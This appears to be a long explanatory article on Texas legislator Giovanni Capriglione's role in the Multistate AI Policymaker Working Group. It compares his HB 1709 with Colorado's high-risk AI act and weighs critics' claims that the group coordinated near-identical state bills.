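# Giovanni Capriglione and the Multistate AI Policymaker Working Group

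## The working group and Capriglione's seat on its steering committee

Giovanni Capriglione is a Republican member of the Texas House of Representatives from Southlake, in Tarrant County, with a background in business and technology. In 2023 he led passage of the state's consumer data privacy law and a law creating an Artificial Intelligence Advisory Council, which studies how Texas agencies use AI and which he later co-chaired. He became chair of a new House select committee on AI in April 2024. He was also a vice chair of the National Conference of State Legislatures (NCSL) AI task force and sat on the steering committee of the Multistate AI Policymaker Working Group. Pluribus News, which covers state government, mentions most of these posts in its October 2024 profile, *Texas lawmaker unveils sweeping AI bill for 2025*.

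The working group is a bipartisan network of state lawmakers who meet to discuss AI legislation. Senator James Maroney of Connecticut, a Democrat, chairs it. The Future of Privacy Forum (FPF), a Washington think tank funded mostly by the private sector, convened it until 25 February 2025, when FPF withdrew amid criticism from opponents of state AI laws.

Lawmakers had reason to coordinate because Congress had passed no comprehensive law on data privacy or AI, so states were writing their own, and technology companies had long complained about having to comply with a patchwork of state laws. Maroney said legislators had heard that complaint "loud and clear", according to Pluribus News' *Multistate AI working group swells to more than 200 lawmakers*. He wanted lawmakers to agree early on concepts and definitions and let each state tailor the rest.

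### The basic terms

The bills share a small set of terms, most of which can be explained with a hiring example. Suppose a software company sells a program that ranks job applicants, and a hospital uses it to choose staff. The software company is the developer, the party that builds or substantially modifies an AI system. The hospital is the deployer, the party that uses the system to make decisions about people. Hiring is a consequential decision because it has a legal or similarly significant effect on a person's access to things such as work, credit, housing, insurance, schooling or health care. The program is a high-risk AI system if it makes that decision or influences it enough. Algorithmic discrimination occurs if using the program results in unlawful differential treatment of a protected group, or an unlawful differential impact on one, for instance by pushing older applicants down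 the list. An impact assessment is the hospital's written review of the program's purpose, its risk of discrimination and the steps taken against that risk.

The hardest point to settle was how much a system must influence a decision to be covered. *U.S. State AI Legislation*, a report by FPF staff (Rice, Francis and Lamont, 2024), describes three thresholds that legislators had tried. The lowest covers any system that facilitates a decision, which industry representatives said could include spreadsheets and scheduling tools. The highest covers only a system that is the controlling factor, and civil rights groups said a company could avoid it by having an employee rubber-stamp the output. Maroney's 2024 bill introduced a middle threshold, "substantial factor", which Colorado then defined as AI-generated content that assists in making a consequential decision and is capable of altering the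 outcome. Industry representatives and civil rights groups disliked this threshold too.

The same report explains why the bills split duties between developer and deployer. A developer knows how it trained and tested a system but often cannot see how customers use it, while a deployer sees the results but may know nothing about the training. So developers mostly have to test and document the system, and deployers have to notify the people affected and monitor the system in use.

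### From privacy law to AI

The group grew out of an earlier round of state privacy legislation. Robert Rodriguez, the Democratic majority leader of the Colorado Senate, sponsored his state's 2021 consumer privacy law, the third of its kind in the country. On the Regulatory Oversight Podcast's *AI, Algorithms, and Accountability* (2026), he recalled that Maroney contacted him after it passed to ask how he had done it. Maroney's own bill became law in 2022, other states followed, and the sponsors kept comparing notes on definitions and pitfalls. Rodriguez said they first discussed AI in 2022. Maroney had earlier told a conference audience much the same story, according to *What's next for US state-level AI legislation* (2023), an article from IAPP, the professional association for privacy specialists. He added that legislators tend to work in isolation from other states and that many members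 of the group had no background in technology.

David Stauss, a privacy lawyer who appeared on the podcast with Rodriguez, said states had started from incompatible models when they wrote their privacy laws, and he thought it close to miraculous that the resulting laws were as interoperable as they are. He said the idea behind the AI group was "let's not do it the hard way again". Stauss is sympathetic to the group, which he thinks has been unfairly maligned, but his account of its purpose matches what Maroney was telling reporters at the time.

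In May 2023, Maroney told Pluribus News that he planned to convene a group. Regular meetings began that September with more than 60 lawmakers from over half the states. A month later, about 90 legislators and staff from roughly 30 states were taking part, according to Axios' *California leads the country in AI regulation* (2023). The 2022 and 2023 starting dates are compatible if a few sponsors of privacy bills began discussing AI in 2022 and a larger group hosted by FPF formed the next year.

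At that stage the participants openly wanted a model bill. Axios described the biweekly meetings as an effort to write a bill template, with aligned definitions and broad guardrails, that every state could use as a starting point. Maroney said he hoped for "some good model legislation". The interstate group helped create his 2024 bill, according to Bloomberg Law's *Connecticut Lawmaker Gains Prominence as States Grapple With AI* (2024). The bill failed in Connecticut after Governor Ned Lamont opposed it, but it became the model for the Colorado AI Act, the first state law on high-risk AI systems. Rodriguez, who sponsored the Colorado act, said on the podcast that it too had started through the multistate group.

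Pluribus News' *Lawmakers call out tech industry lobbying on AI regulation* describes a news conference that Maroney held over Zoom on April 18, 2024, to complain about industry lobbying. Capriglione spoke, as did Maroney, Rodriguez, Senator Shelley Hughes of Alaska, Delegate Michelle Maldonado of Virginia and Representative Zack Hawkins of North Carolina. A seventh legislator, Todd Jones of Georgia, could not get in because lobbyists had obtained the link and filled the virtual room. Capriglione said he was "incredibly dismayed" that companies which had told him a year earlier they wanted state regulation were now fighting it. He and Maldonado advised lobbyists not to ask for exemptions for their own industries.

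Five of the six speakers at this event were on the working group's steering committee when FPF published the list that autumn, but that does not make the event a meeting of the group. Pluribus News traced the speakers' acquaintance to earlier work on cybersecurity and privacy and to the NCSL task force, so Capriglione had other ways of knowing Maroney and Rodriguez.

FPF announced the expanded group on 21 October 2024, with over 200 lawmakers from more than 45 states. *Texas Proposal Targets AI Developers, Deployers, and Distributors*, a bulletin from the bill-tracking firm MultiState, described it as twice the size of the group Maroney organised the year before. Maroney said around the same time that only North Dakota, Alabama and Indiana were missing.

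### Rules and steering committee

The group's own web page, Future of Privacy Forum's *Multistate AI Policymaker Working Group*, gives the fullest account of how it worked. Any state legislator, state-level public official or current member of their staff could join. Meetings alternated between open sessions, where outside experts gave presentations and joined roundtable discussions, and closed sessions, where lawmakers and staff could speak candidly among themselves about issues and approaches. Besides high-risk AI, the meetings covered data privacy, enforcement, workforce training and non-consensual intimate images.

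All sessions ran under the Chatham House Rule, which usually lets participants repeat what they heard as long as they do not identify the speaker. FPF described a stricter practice, in which participants did not share details of the conversations with anyone else, including other FPF staff. FPF's corporate members had no contact with the group unless the steering committee invited one of them to speak as an expert. The group's published records therefore show that Capriglione held a seat on the committee, but not what he said in that role.

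According to the records, the steering committee chose the topics, agenda and speakers. FPF, which called itself a neutral facilitator, helped find experts and ran the logistics. It did not give the committee power to approve or reject bills. A committee member could therefore influence what 200 legislators heard about AI without drafting any of the texts that circulated among them.

Eleven people sat on the committee. Seven were Democratic legislators: Maroney, Rodriguez, Maldonado, Senator Katie Fry Hester of Maryland, Senator Kristen Gonzalez of New York, and Representatives Steve Elkins and Kristin Bahner of Minnesota. The three Republicans were Capriglione, Hughes and Representative Fiona McFarland of Florida. Maureen Mahoney, an official of the California Privacy Protection Agency, was the only member who was not a legislator. The published lists do not give members' joining dates.

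Maroney and Rodriguez had the most experience legislating on AI. Maroney had built the network, helped write Connecticut's privacy law, and passed a 2023 act on the state government's own use of AI before trying to regulate the private sector. Rodriguez, unlike Maroney, had a law on high-risk systems enacted. He called it a "chassis" of assessments and transparency on which legislators could later build rules for each industry, and he said the drafters had taken some definitions from the European Union's AI Act. Capriglione came from a large Republican state that had already passed a privacy law and had a select committee working on AI.

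### The open letter of December 2024

In December 2024 members of the group published an open letter through IAPP. They wrote that Congress would probably not act and that they had been working together since 2022. They then set out three shared beliefs:

- Strong consumer data privacy laws should be the basis of state AI policy.
- Consumers have a right to know when AI is making a consequential decision about their lives.
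- Systems that make important decisions or manage critical infrastructure need the possibility of human oversight.

Sixty-two legislators from 32 states signed the letter, including five each from Connecticut and Virginia. Capriglione was the only Texan. All eleven steering committee members signed except McFarland and Mahoney. The letter does not list party affiliations, but Privacy Daily's *Multistate AI Group Seeks GOP Buy-In Against 10-Year Moratorium* (2025) named Capriglione among the Republican signatories and noted others from Kentucky, Alaska and Montana.

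The three beliefs are general enough that a legislator could hold them and still oppose a bill like Colorado's. The letter is more specific about plans. The signatories wrote that they were working together on legislation for 2025, planned to release draft models by the beginning of January, and would gather feedback in virtual sessions. FPF had described the group differently to the public. According to the group's web page, it "does not aim to advance specific policies, frameworks, or proposals", although individual members, including those on the steering committee, might file bills or release model legislation on their own initiative. Yet that autumn, in Government Technology's *Conn. Lawmaker Leads Large-Scale Talks on AI Regulations*, Maroney described the twice-monthly meetings as an attempt "to come up with a common framework".

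Reconciling these statements requires a fine distinction between the group, which adopted nothing as a body, and its members, who drafted together. FPF wrote that model legislation from lawmakers affiliated with the group implied no endorsement by other members, the steering committee or FPF, and the letter included nearly the same disclaimer for members and the committee. The disclaimer means that neither Capriglione's seat nor his signature commits him to any particular text. He did, however, sign a statement that "we" would release draft models within weeks, and the drafts did appear. Consumer Federation of America's *CFA Testifies on State AI Legislation Model to Multistate Group of Lawmakers* (2025) records that the federation gave the group testimony in January 2025 on three separate texts, one from Texas, one from Connecticut and a multistate framework.

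### Capriglione's own words

Capriglione has said little in public about the group, and his known remarks do not explain why he joined. He came closest at the April 2024 news conference, where he spoke of "a bipartisan effort, a multi-state effort, a bicameral effort" to write commonsense rules for AI. He said "the frameworks that we've created" were meant to protect good actors and punish bad ones. He had not yet released an AI bill of his own, so "we" may well refer to work with legislators from other states, though he could also have been speaking loosely for everyone on the call.

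He said more about why states should legislate at all. In a 2024 slide presentation, he gave federal inaction as one reason for Texas to act and warned against repeating the thirty-year wait for a consumer privacy law. In June 2025, he told the reporter for IAPP's *Governor signs Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act* that states had taken up AI partly because they knew they had been late on privacy. Rodriguez drew the same lesson from the privacy years, but both had sponsored privacy laws and could easily have reached it separately.

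Capriglione's statements about drawing on other states' laws are mixed. When he circulated the draft of HB 1709 in October 2024, he told stakeholders that he had tried to "adapt best practices into a uniquely Texan framework", without naming the states or laws. A few weeks earlier, he had said that some other states' laws were "probably too heavy-handed", in WFAA's *A North Texas lawmaker says AI will impact Texas jobs*. MultiState's *Scaled Back AI Governance Bill Sent to Texas Governor* (2025) quotes him that autumn describing his goal as "a red state model" for others to look at. A legislator who wants to offer Republican states an alternative has good reason to take part in a group where Democrats are developing their own model, but Capriglione never gave that as his motive.

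There is one small sign that Capriglione's select committee paid attention to other states' drafting. In the Texas House Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence and Emerging Technologies' *Interim Report to the Eighty-Ninth Texas Legislature* (2024), the members observed that the definition of AI in Texas statute came from a 2019 European expert group and that newer state laws preferred the one from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). Maroney's working group wanted common definitions of this kind. But Rice and colleagues found a consensus on the OECD definition well beyond the states, so the committee could have found it without the working group.

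## The shared framework for high-risk AI and the Texas bill compared

The working group's closed sessions were confidential, but its members' bills are public. HB 1709 follows Colorado's 2024 law closely, in places word for word, but differs in ways that would have changed which companies had to comply. It also has chapters with no counterpart in the Colorado law.

### From Connecticut to the multistate framework

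Maroney's 2024 bill in Connecticut, SB 2, changed before the state Senate voted on it. An early version, the Connecticut General Assembly's *Committee Bill No. 2* (2024), already required developers to use reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. The Assembly's *Substitute Bill No. 2* (2024) covered only systems that a company had specifically developed and marketed, or substantially modified, to make a consequential decision or be a "controlling factor" in one. The later version, which Rice (2024) summarises in *Connecticut Senate Bill 2 Two-Pager Cheat Sheet*, lowered the threshold to "substantial factor" and so covered more systems. The Senate passed the bill 24 to 12 on 24 April 2024, with Democrats in favour and Republicans opposed, according to the Connecticut Senate Democrats' *Senator Maroney Leads Advancement of Landmark Artificial Intelligence Legislation*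 (2024).

Rodriguez had introduced SB 24-205, Colorado's version, two weeks before that vote. It cleared both chambers in four weeks, and the governor signed it on 17 May, according to the bill history in the Colorado General Assembly's *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The sponsors kept working on the text after that. MLex's *More AI legislative proposals coming from US states* reports that a Colorado task force seeking changes to the law coordinated with the working group.

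MultiState's *The New Wave of Comprehensive Consumer Protection AI Bills* (2025) counted 11 bills of this type in seven states by mid-January 2025, including HB 1709. It reported that the working group's discussions had built consensus on the core requirements of the Connecticut and Colorado texts, and that members planned to introduce such bills in at least a dozen states.

The multistate framework went out for comment the same month. The programme for the hearings, the Future of Privacy Forum's *Public Feedback Sessions for Multi-State AI Policy Working Group* (2025), lists a "High-Risk AI" framework based on Maroney's and Rodriguez's legislation separately from HB 1709, "drafted by Rep. Capriglione". Colorado's act is therefore the best guide to how the framework worked, but the two were not identical. In *Testimony of Bethany Abbate* (2025), Abbate told the group on behalf of the Software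 and Information Industry Association (SIIA) that the framework and its Connecticut variant defined consequential decisions in education too broadly. She preferred the Texas wording, "education enrollment or an education opportunity". Colorado's act used the same phrase, so on this point HB 1709 was closer to Colorado law than the framework was.

### What makes a system high-risk

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) kept Connecticut's "substantial factor" threshold. Under the bill, a system met that threshold if its output assisted in a consequential decision and could alter the outcome.

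The October 2024 draft, titled *Texas Responsible AI Governance Act*, covered any system that was a "contributing factor", which sounds broader than Colorado's test. The filed version of HB 1709, the Texas Legislature's *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act*, used "substantial factor" instead but defined it much more narrowly. The factor had to be likely to alter the outcome, and decision-makers had to weigh it more heavily than any other factor. A system that counted for a third of a decision would normally meet Colorado's definition, but it would fall outside the Texas bill if any other factor counted for more.

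Other related bills also kept the term "substantial factor" but changed its meaning. Virginia's HB 2094 required a substantial factor to be the "principal basis" for the decision, as SIIA (2025) noted when it asked New Mexico legislators to narrow their own definition. A company working in several states could therefore have to run a separate test for each law, even if the laws all used the same phrase.

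HB 1709 covered more kinds of decision than Colorado's law. Both lists included education, employment, finance, essential government services, health care, housing, insurance and legal services. Texas added criminal sentencing and parole, residential utilities, transport, elections and "constitutionally protected services or products". Connecticut's bill had also covered criminal assessments, and Rice and colleagues describe a California bill, AB 2930, that listed utilities, transport, criminal justice and voting. The Texas list could therefore have had models other than Colorado's law.

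### What developers and deployers had to do

Both texts state the developer's main duty in the same 38-word sentence, except for Colorado's start date. Developers had to use reasonable care to protect consumers from known or reasonably foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination arising from a system's intended uses. Deployers had a similar duty. If a company met the law's specific obligations, the state had to presume that it had used reasonable care, although the attorney general could try to prove otherwise.

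California's AB 2930 instead prohibited companies from supplying or using a tool if an assessment found a reasonable risk of discrimination. Rice and colleagues explain that a duty of care depends on circumstances and industry standards, whereas a ban is more likely to make a company liable even if it was careful. Industry favoured the duty of care, but consumer advocates worried that it departed from civil rights standards.

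Developers in both states had to give deployers written information about a system's proper uses, training data, known limitations and risk of discrimination. Texas called this document a High-Risk Report and required it to include performance metrics drawn from guidance by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Unlike HB 1709, Colorado's law also required developers and deployers to publish summaries of their high-risk systems on their websites.

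Deployers had to adopt a risk management policy and complete an impact assessment every year, and again within 90 days of a substantial modification. Colorado required the assessment to cover seven things, from the system's purpose to how the deployer would monitor it in use. HB 1709 lists the same seven in the same order, with a few words changed in one, and adds an eighth on cybersecurity.

HB 1709 was stricter than Colorado's law about systems that caused discrimination or did not comply. Colorado gave a company up to 90 days to tell the attorney general that its system had caused discrimination, while HB 1709 required a deployer to report it as soon as practicable and to tell the affected consumers. Under HB 1709, any company that knew a system did not comply had to withdraw it or stop using it until it complied. The bill also required developers to have a risk management policy, which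 Colorado required only from deployers.

### Notice, appeal, exemptions and enforcement

Colorado required deployers to notify people before using a high-risk system to decide something about them. If the decision went against them, the deployer had to give the main reasons, explain how the system had contributed, and identify the type and source of the data. People could correct wrong data and appeal, with human review if technically feasible.

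HB 1709 required more detail in its notice, including the factors in the decision and the division of work between people and software. But the notice applied only to systems "intended to interact with consumers". A person could appeal a decision that harmed their "health, safety, or fundamental rights", though the appeal clause did not mention human review, and could demand an explanation of the system's role.

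The exemptions differed most in their treatment of small companies. Colorado excused deployers with fewer than 50 employees from the risk policy, the impact assessment and the website statement if they did not train the system on their own data and met other conditions. They still had to use reasonable care and give notice. HB 1709 exempted every small business, as defined by the federal Small Business Administration, from the entire chapter on high-risk systems and banned uses. The federal size limits vary by industry, and some manufacturers with more than 500 employees qualify. Developers of open-source systems could also qualify for an exemption under the Texas bill. Colorado treated many banks and insurers as compliant if they were already subject to comparable rules, but HB 1709 had no such provision.

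In both states the attorney general enforced the rules. Colorado gave companies a defence if they found and fixed a violation themselves and followed a recognised risk framework such as NIST's. Texas gave them 30 days to fix a violation after a warning. Companies that missed the deadline faced fines of $50,000 to $100,000 per violation. Fines were up to $200,000 for banned uses and violations that could not be fixed, and companies that continued a violation faced daily fines.

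Colorado expressly ruled out private lawsuits under the act. The October draft in Texas had allowed limited suits, in which people could ask a court to stop a banned use or declare it unlawful, according to Covington's *Texas Legislature to Consider Sweeping AI Legislation in 2025* (2024). The filed bill dropped that right.

### What Texas added

HB 1709 created a third regulated role, the distributor, for any company that put an AI system on the market but was not its developer. Distributors had to use reasonable care and withdraw systems that did not comply. A distributor that put its own trademark on a high-risk system took on all the developer's duties.

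The bill also banned six uses of AI outright, whether or not the system was high-risk:

- manipulating people into harmful decisions through subliminal or deceptive techniques
- social scoring
- identifying individuals from biometric data gathered from public sources
- inferring sensitive attributes, such as political opinions, from biometric data
- exploiting personal characteristics to distort behaviour in a harmful way
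- producing child sexual abuse material or unlawful sexual deepfakes

According to MultiState, the October draft had a seventh ban, on recognising people's emotions without consent. Since the small-business exemption covered the whole chapter, the bill would also have exempted small companies from these bans.

A ten-member AI council attached to the governor's office would have advised state agencies and made rules on safety and fairness. It would also have investigated both technology companies' influence over regulation and tools "designed to censor competitors or users". A regulatory sandbox would have let approved companies test systems for up to 36 months without full compliance, though the bans would still have applied. The Texas Workforce Commission would have given training grants to AI companies, schools and community colleges.

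Some of these additions had precedents within the group. Rice notes that Maroney's bill also had workforce programmes and a ban on sharing non-consensual synthetic intimate images. The Colorado act has no counterpart to the council or the sandbox, which fit Capriglione's stated aim of a Texan version.

### A hiring tool under both texts

Suppose a large employer buys a program from a large vendor to rank 1,000 job applicants, and its recruiters interview the top 50. The program is clearly high-risk in Colorado, because its ranking helps decide who gets an interview. It is probably high-risk in Texas too, since the ranking alone has eliminated 950 people. But if recruiters read all 1,000 applications and gave the ranking 30% of the weight and work experience 40%, Colorado's law would still apply and HB 1709 would not.

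The vendor must give the employer much the same information in both states: what the program is for, what kind of data it was trained on, and where it might discriminate. In Colorado, the vendor must also publish a summary of its high-risk systems. In Texas, it must have its own risk management policy, and must fix or recall the program if it has reason to believe the program breaks the rules. A start-up selling the same program would probably have no such duties in Texas, but Colorado had no general exemption for small developers.

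In both states, the employer must have a risk management policy and complete the impact assessment. Colorado also requires it to notify all 1,000 applicants before the decision. Texas might not require this notice, because a program that sorts applications in the background arguably does not "interact" with anyone.

A rejected job applicant in Colorado can demand the reasons, correct an error such as a wrong employment date, and appeal. Under Texas's HB 1709, the applicant would first have to qualify as a consumer, and the bill's definition excludes anyone "acting in a commercial or employment context". Read literally, this exclusion could shut out job applicants, even though the bill lists employment among its consequential decisions. Many state privacy laws have the same exclusion, and Capriglione may have carried it over without meaning to exclude applicants. A court might have decided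 that someone applying for a job is not yet acting in an employment context. Even then, the applicant would have to show that not getting the job affected their health, safety or fundamental rights before they could appeal.

The applicant cannot sue for a breach of the AI rules under either text, but can complain to the attorney general. Colorado's act also preserves the applicant's rights under existing discrimination law.

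### The feedback sessions of January 2025

The working group took comments on the framework and HB 1709 in two public sessions on 27 January 2025, streamed live on YouTube. The programme scheduled 15 witnesses, with five minutes each and up to ten for questions. Maroney, as chair, chose the speakers, some by lottery from people who had asked to take part. Eight represented technology companies or their trade associations, including Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Workday. Five came from labour, consumer and civil liberties groups, and the other two came from Duke University and the Abundance Institute, a free-market think tank. Senator Hester of Maryland opened the morning session and Maroney opened the afternoon session. Capriglione appears in the programme only as the drafter of HB 1709.

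Abbate said that HB 1709 largely aligned with Colorado's law and praised its workforce grants, but she found key terms such as "high-risk", "substantial factor" and "algorithmic discrimination" ambiguous. She wanted the framework to count only measurable, demonstrable harm as discrimination. She also objected to the distributor role because the bill did not make clear how developers, distributors and deployers shared responsibility, and she warned that the council and the attorney general might clash. Her complaint about distributors has some merit, because HB 1709 gave all three parties a duty of reasonable care. A company that only resold the hiring program would have had to guard against discrimination without having built the program or seen the applicants.

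Consumer groups wanted the bills to be broader and stricter. The Consumer Federation of America criticised overbroad exemptions and defences, and asked for enforcement resources and a private right of action (a right for individuals to sue). The Electronic Privacy Information Center urged lawmakers to prohibit algorithmic discrimination outright, close loopholes in the definitions and let people sue (EPIC, 2025). The small-business exemption in HB 1709 is clearly open to this criticism, because it excluded companies regardless of how much harm their systems might do. Narrowing the definitions to satisfy the software industry would have strengthened the consumer groups' objections.

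### What the shared wording proves

The matching passages are so long and specific that whoever drafted HB 1709 must have worked from Colorado's text or a closely related one. But Colorado's act had been public for five months when Capriglione released his draft, so he or his staff could have copied it without the working group's help.

Legislators commonly borrow from each other this way. Aspen Digital's *Defining Technologies of our Time AI 2026* (2026) traces how definitions pass from bill to bill and offers them to drafters as "a menu of options". The Rhode Island General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Act* defines algorithmic discrimination in nearly the same words as Colorado's, but adds an "integrator" role that Colorado's does not have.

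HB 1709 also departs from the common text in its definition of AI. Most state bills, including Colorado's, define AI in nearly the same words, according to MultiState's *AI Policy Defined*. Capriglione's select committee had noticed that newer state laws tended to use the OECD definition, but HB 1709 used a different one, based on machine learning and statistical models.

The timing is also inconclusive. When the Texas draft appeared in October 2024, MultiState called it a likely preview of the group's model legislation. The group did not release its framework for comment until January, so the October draft could not have drawn on the published version, but it could have drawn on unpublished versions or on Colorado's act. Dated drafts or emails would be better evidence, as would distinctive wording that HB 1709 shared with the framework but with no earlier public bill.

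Only one large study has measured copying in AI bills, and it does not resolve this question. *Using AI to Make Sense of AI Policy* (Pham, Radiya-Dixit and colleagues, 2025), a report from the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and Brown University, compared 1,804 state and federal bills with three model bills, one each from Workday, the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law and the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC). The researchers scored the similarity of sentences of at least ten words by how many insertions and deletions would turn one into the other. They called a bill highly similar to a model if at least ten of the model's sentences scored 80% or more.

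Twelve bills met that standard for the Lawyers' Committee model, nine for Workday's and four for ALEC's. Connecticut's SB 2 did not meet it for Workday's. No Texas bill matched the Workday or Lawyers' Committee models, and one matched ALEC's, though the state-by-state chart of matches does not name it. The working group's framework was not among the three models, so these numbers do not measure how much HB 1709 shares with that framework or with the Colorado act. The researchers also trimmed bills of more than 5,000 words to the passages around their search terms. HB 1709 is longer than that, so their method could have missed some sentences it shares with other texts.

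## The charge that the group coordinated a patchwork, and the replies

Critics of the working group and the state bills linked to it have alleged that outsiders steered near-copies of one bill into Texas and other states, that technology companies shaped the drafts, and that federal grants paid for the work. Any one of these claims could be true without the others, so each needs its own evidence.

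### Near-copies steered from outside Texas

Dean Ball, a policy analyst who opposes this type of law, made the accusation early on, in *California, Hold My Beer*, an article in his newsletter Hyperdimensional. He wrote that a well-funded technology policy organisation had drafted the core of the Texas bill, and he named FPF as the leader of the multistate effort. His evidence was that four steering committee members (Maldonado, Rodriguez, Maroney and, most recently, Capriglione) had introduced strikingly similar bills within about a year. He conceded that he could find little about who took part in the group.

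Four similar bills from four people on the same committee suggest a common source, but they don't show that FPF wrote it. The provisions Ball attacked most fiercely are the hardest to trace to the group. He argued that the October draft would have outlawed GPT-4o, then a leading OpenAI model, because the draft banned systems capable of inferring a person's emotions without consent. He also objected to the proposed AI council's power to make binding rules. Neither provision had a counterpart in Colorado's act.

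Brian Chau, a software engineer and writer, took up the accusation in UnHerd on 24 January 2025. He wrote that members of the group had introduced more than ten "almost identical" bills, and that the group, dominated by Democrats, was trying to pass the same bill in Republican-led states. He objected mainly to liability for disparate impact, which occurs when a rule that looks neutral harms one protected group more than others.

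HB 1709 was a poor example of this by the time Chau wrote. Ball had already pointed out, in Hyperdimensional's *Texas Plows Ahead*, that the filed version no longer mentioned differential impact in its definition of algorithmic discrimination. He thought courts would probably allow differential impact claims anyway, but the change set the Texas bill apart from related bills. Chau and Ball were also not entirely independent critics, since they had co-written a proposal on preemption the previous autumn.

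Ball made the charge most carefully in February. *The EU AI Act is Coming to America* (Ball, 2025) listed twelve states considering laws substantially similar to Colorado's: California, Connecticut, Illinois, Iowa, Maryland, Massachusetts, Nebraska, New Mexico, New York, Oklahoma, Texas and Virginia. Republicans controlled only four of them, which is hard to reconcile with Chau's account of a campaign aimed at Republican states.

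Ball wrote that the bills often used identical language and that nearly every legislator on the steering committee had introduced one. The second claim looks too strong, because his list, even with Colorado added, covers the home states of only six of the committee's ten legislators. The other four served in Alaska, Florida and Minnesota. He also noted that FPF staff had written broadly supportive opinion pieces and that legislators had publicly thanked them for their help. By then he had dropped his earlier claim about who drafted the core of the bill. He wrote that nobody could say who had led the work, but that he found it hard to believe FPF had been entirely neutral. The evidence supports this conclusion much better than the earlier claim.

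*Texas Could Blow Its Shot at Leading the AI Revolution*, in the libertarian magazine Reason, made the charge less carefully. It accused the group of "spamming statehouses with copypasta legislation", copypasta being internet slang for text that people copy and paste. The article treated bills in Texas, Virginia and California as the same, but the California bill, SB 1047, dealt with catastrophic harm from the most expensive AI models. Ball, who disliked both bills, explained that SB 1047 applied to developers of models costing over $100 million and to harms above $500 million, whereas the Texas bill, HB 1709, applied to models of any size.

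### The comparison with the EU AI Act

Ball's evidence of European influence is stronger. He compared Virginia's bill with the EU AI Act, which regulates AI systems according to the risk of their use, and found the same four exemptions in almost the same words. Under both texts, a system is not classed as high-risk if it performs a narrow procedural task, improves work that a person has already completed, detects patterns in past decisions, or does preparatory work for an assessment. The rules on impact assessments also overlap, but less closely. For Texas, Ball pointed to the list of banned uses, which borrows heavily from the European one. The law firm Goodwin (2025) also likened Capriglione's first bill to a cross between Colorado's act and the EU's.

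Rodriguez has acknowledged that the drafters took some definitions from the EU law. Ball went further and argued that FPF's role was largely to export European technology regulation to American states. His evidence was mostly FPF's prominent presence in Europe, which is weak support because the EU law is public and any legislator's staff could copy from it.

He also used the EU law to estimate what the state bills would cost. He wrote that the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), a Brussels think tank, had estimated compliance costs at up to 17% of a company's AI spending, and typically 5 to 15%. He presented this as a rough figure and warned that it predated ChatGPT. CEPS had assumed that most AI systems had one narrow purpose, so general-purpose language models could raise the cost.

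Ball misread these percentages. CEPS's *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021) corrected a similar misreading by another think tank. The 17% applies only to high-risk systems, and only at companies that do not already meet any of the requirements. The range of 5 to 15% is the European Commission's estimate of the share of AI systems that would count as high-risk, not a cost, and CEPS assumed 10%. If high-risk systems accounted for a tenth of a company's AI spending, the full 17% would come to 1.7% of the total. Ball's warning about language models still has force, because an office that uses one chatbot for everything might also use it in hiring, and the covered share could then be well above a tenth.

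### Workday's model bill

Civil liberties and labour advocates, by contrast, had complained that the same family of bills was too kind to the technology industry, and in one case they could point to a company's own draft. In March 2024, Suzanne Smalley reported in The Record's *How software giant Workday is driving state legislation to regulate AI* that she had obtained a confidential model bill from Workday, which sells software for managing and hiring staff. Bills in California, Connecticut, Illinois, New York, Rhode Island and Washington contained language close to the model bill's central provisions.

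The advocates objected most to one line, which appeared with slight changes in at least six states' bills. It limited the rules to tools that a company had specifically developed and marketed, or modified, to be the "controlling factor" in a consequential decision. Matt Scherer of the Center for Democracy and Technology called this a loophole that would swallow the law. Without independent audits, an employer could say that its software was not the controlling factor. Workday had a direct interest in the wording, because a rejected job applicant was suing it for discrimination over its hiring software. The company said the lawsuit had no merit.

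A Workday executive also presented the company's ideas to Maroney's multistate working group on 1 March 2024, a spokesperson confirmed. That presentation cannot be the source of the wording in Connecticut's bill, which had appeared on 7 February. Maroney said that Workday had sent him its model bill and that he had considered its ideas. He added that he was still refining the text. The later version replaced "controlling factor" with the broader "substantial factor".

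Workday replied that lawmakers should distinguish decisions controlled by AI from those in which an informed person uses AI but remains accountable. It defended impact assessments as a "tried and tested tool" and said it had not lobbied on AI governance in Rhode Island or Illinois.

None of this reporting concerns HB 1709. Smalley's article came out seven months before Capriglione released his draft, and Texas is not among the states she named. The filed Texas bill had a narrow threshold that was not in the October draft, under which an AI system had to outweigh every other factor in the decision. This would have had much the same effect as Workday's wording, but the words were different. Capriglione had invited comments on the October draft, so any company or trade group might have asked for the change. The researchers at the ACLU and Brown who looked for copies of Workday's model found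 no close match in Texas.

Ball noted that nearly all the large technology companies fund FPF, but said he was not claiming that any of them supported the bills.

### The federal grants and FPF's withdrawal

Chau's article also made the accusation about public money, listing $1.7 million in federal grants to FPF: $1 million from the State Department, $500,000 from the National Science Foundation and the rest from the Department of Energy. He added that FPF had just removed phrases about equity and President Biden's executive order on AI from its website. The day the article appeared, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, challenged FPF's chief executive, Jules Polonetsky, on social media about its role in promoting the legislation. Polonetsky defended FPF as a "neutral facilitator", according to R Street's *Cruz calls out nonprofit that received federal grants*.

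Polonetsky replied in full on 25 February 2025, in a statement published by the Future of Privacy Forum (FPF). He wrote that the grants paid for training on cross-border data flows and work on privacy-enhancing technologies, which let researchers use sensitive data without exposing it. He said FPF had neither sought nor received grant money for the multistate group or any other work on state legislation, and that more than 90% of its funding came from the private sector. He denied that FPF worked to import European-style regulation and said he agreed with Vice President JD Vance that the European model would not work in the United States.

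Polonetsky wrote that FPF had played no role in Capriglione's Texas bill and had taken no position on it. Capriglione had worked on it with the Texas Public Policy Foundation, a conservative group. Polonetsky defended the working group as a place where lawmakers of both parties could find common ground and so reduce the risk of a patchwork of conflicting laws. But he announced that FPF would stop supporting the working group, because he did not want misperceptions about it to damage FPF's reputation for neutrality.

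His denial about Texas is too broad if taken literally. Four weeks earlier, FPF had published the programme for public sessions at which witnesses commented on HB 1709. That was a small role in the bill's public review, but it is not evidence that FPF helped write the bill.

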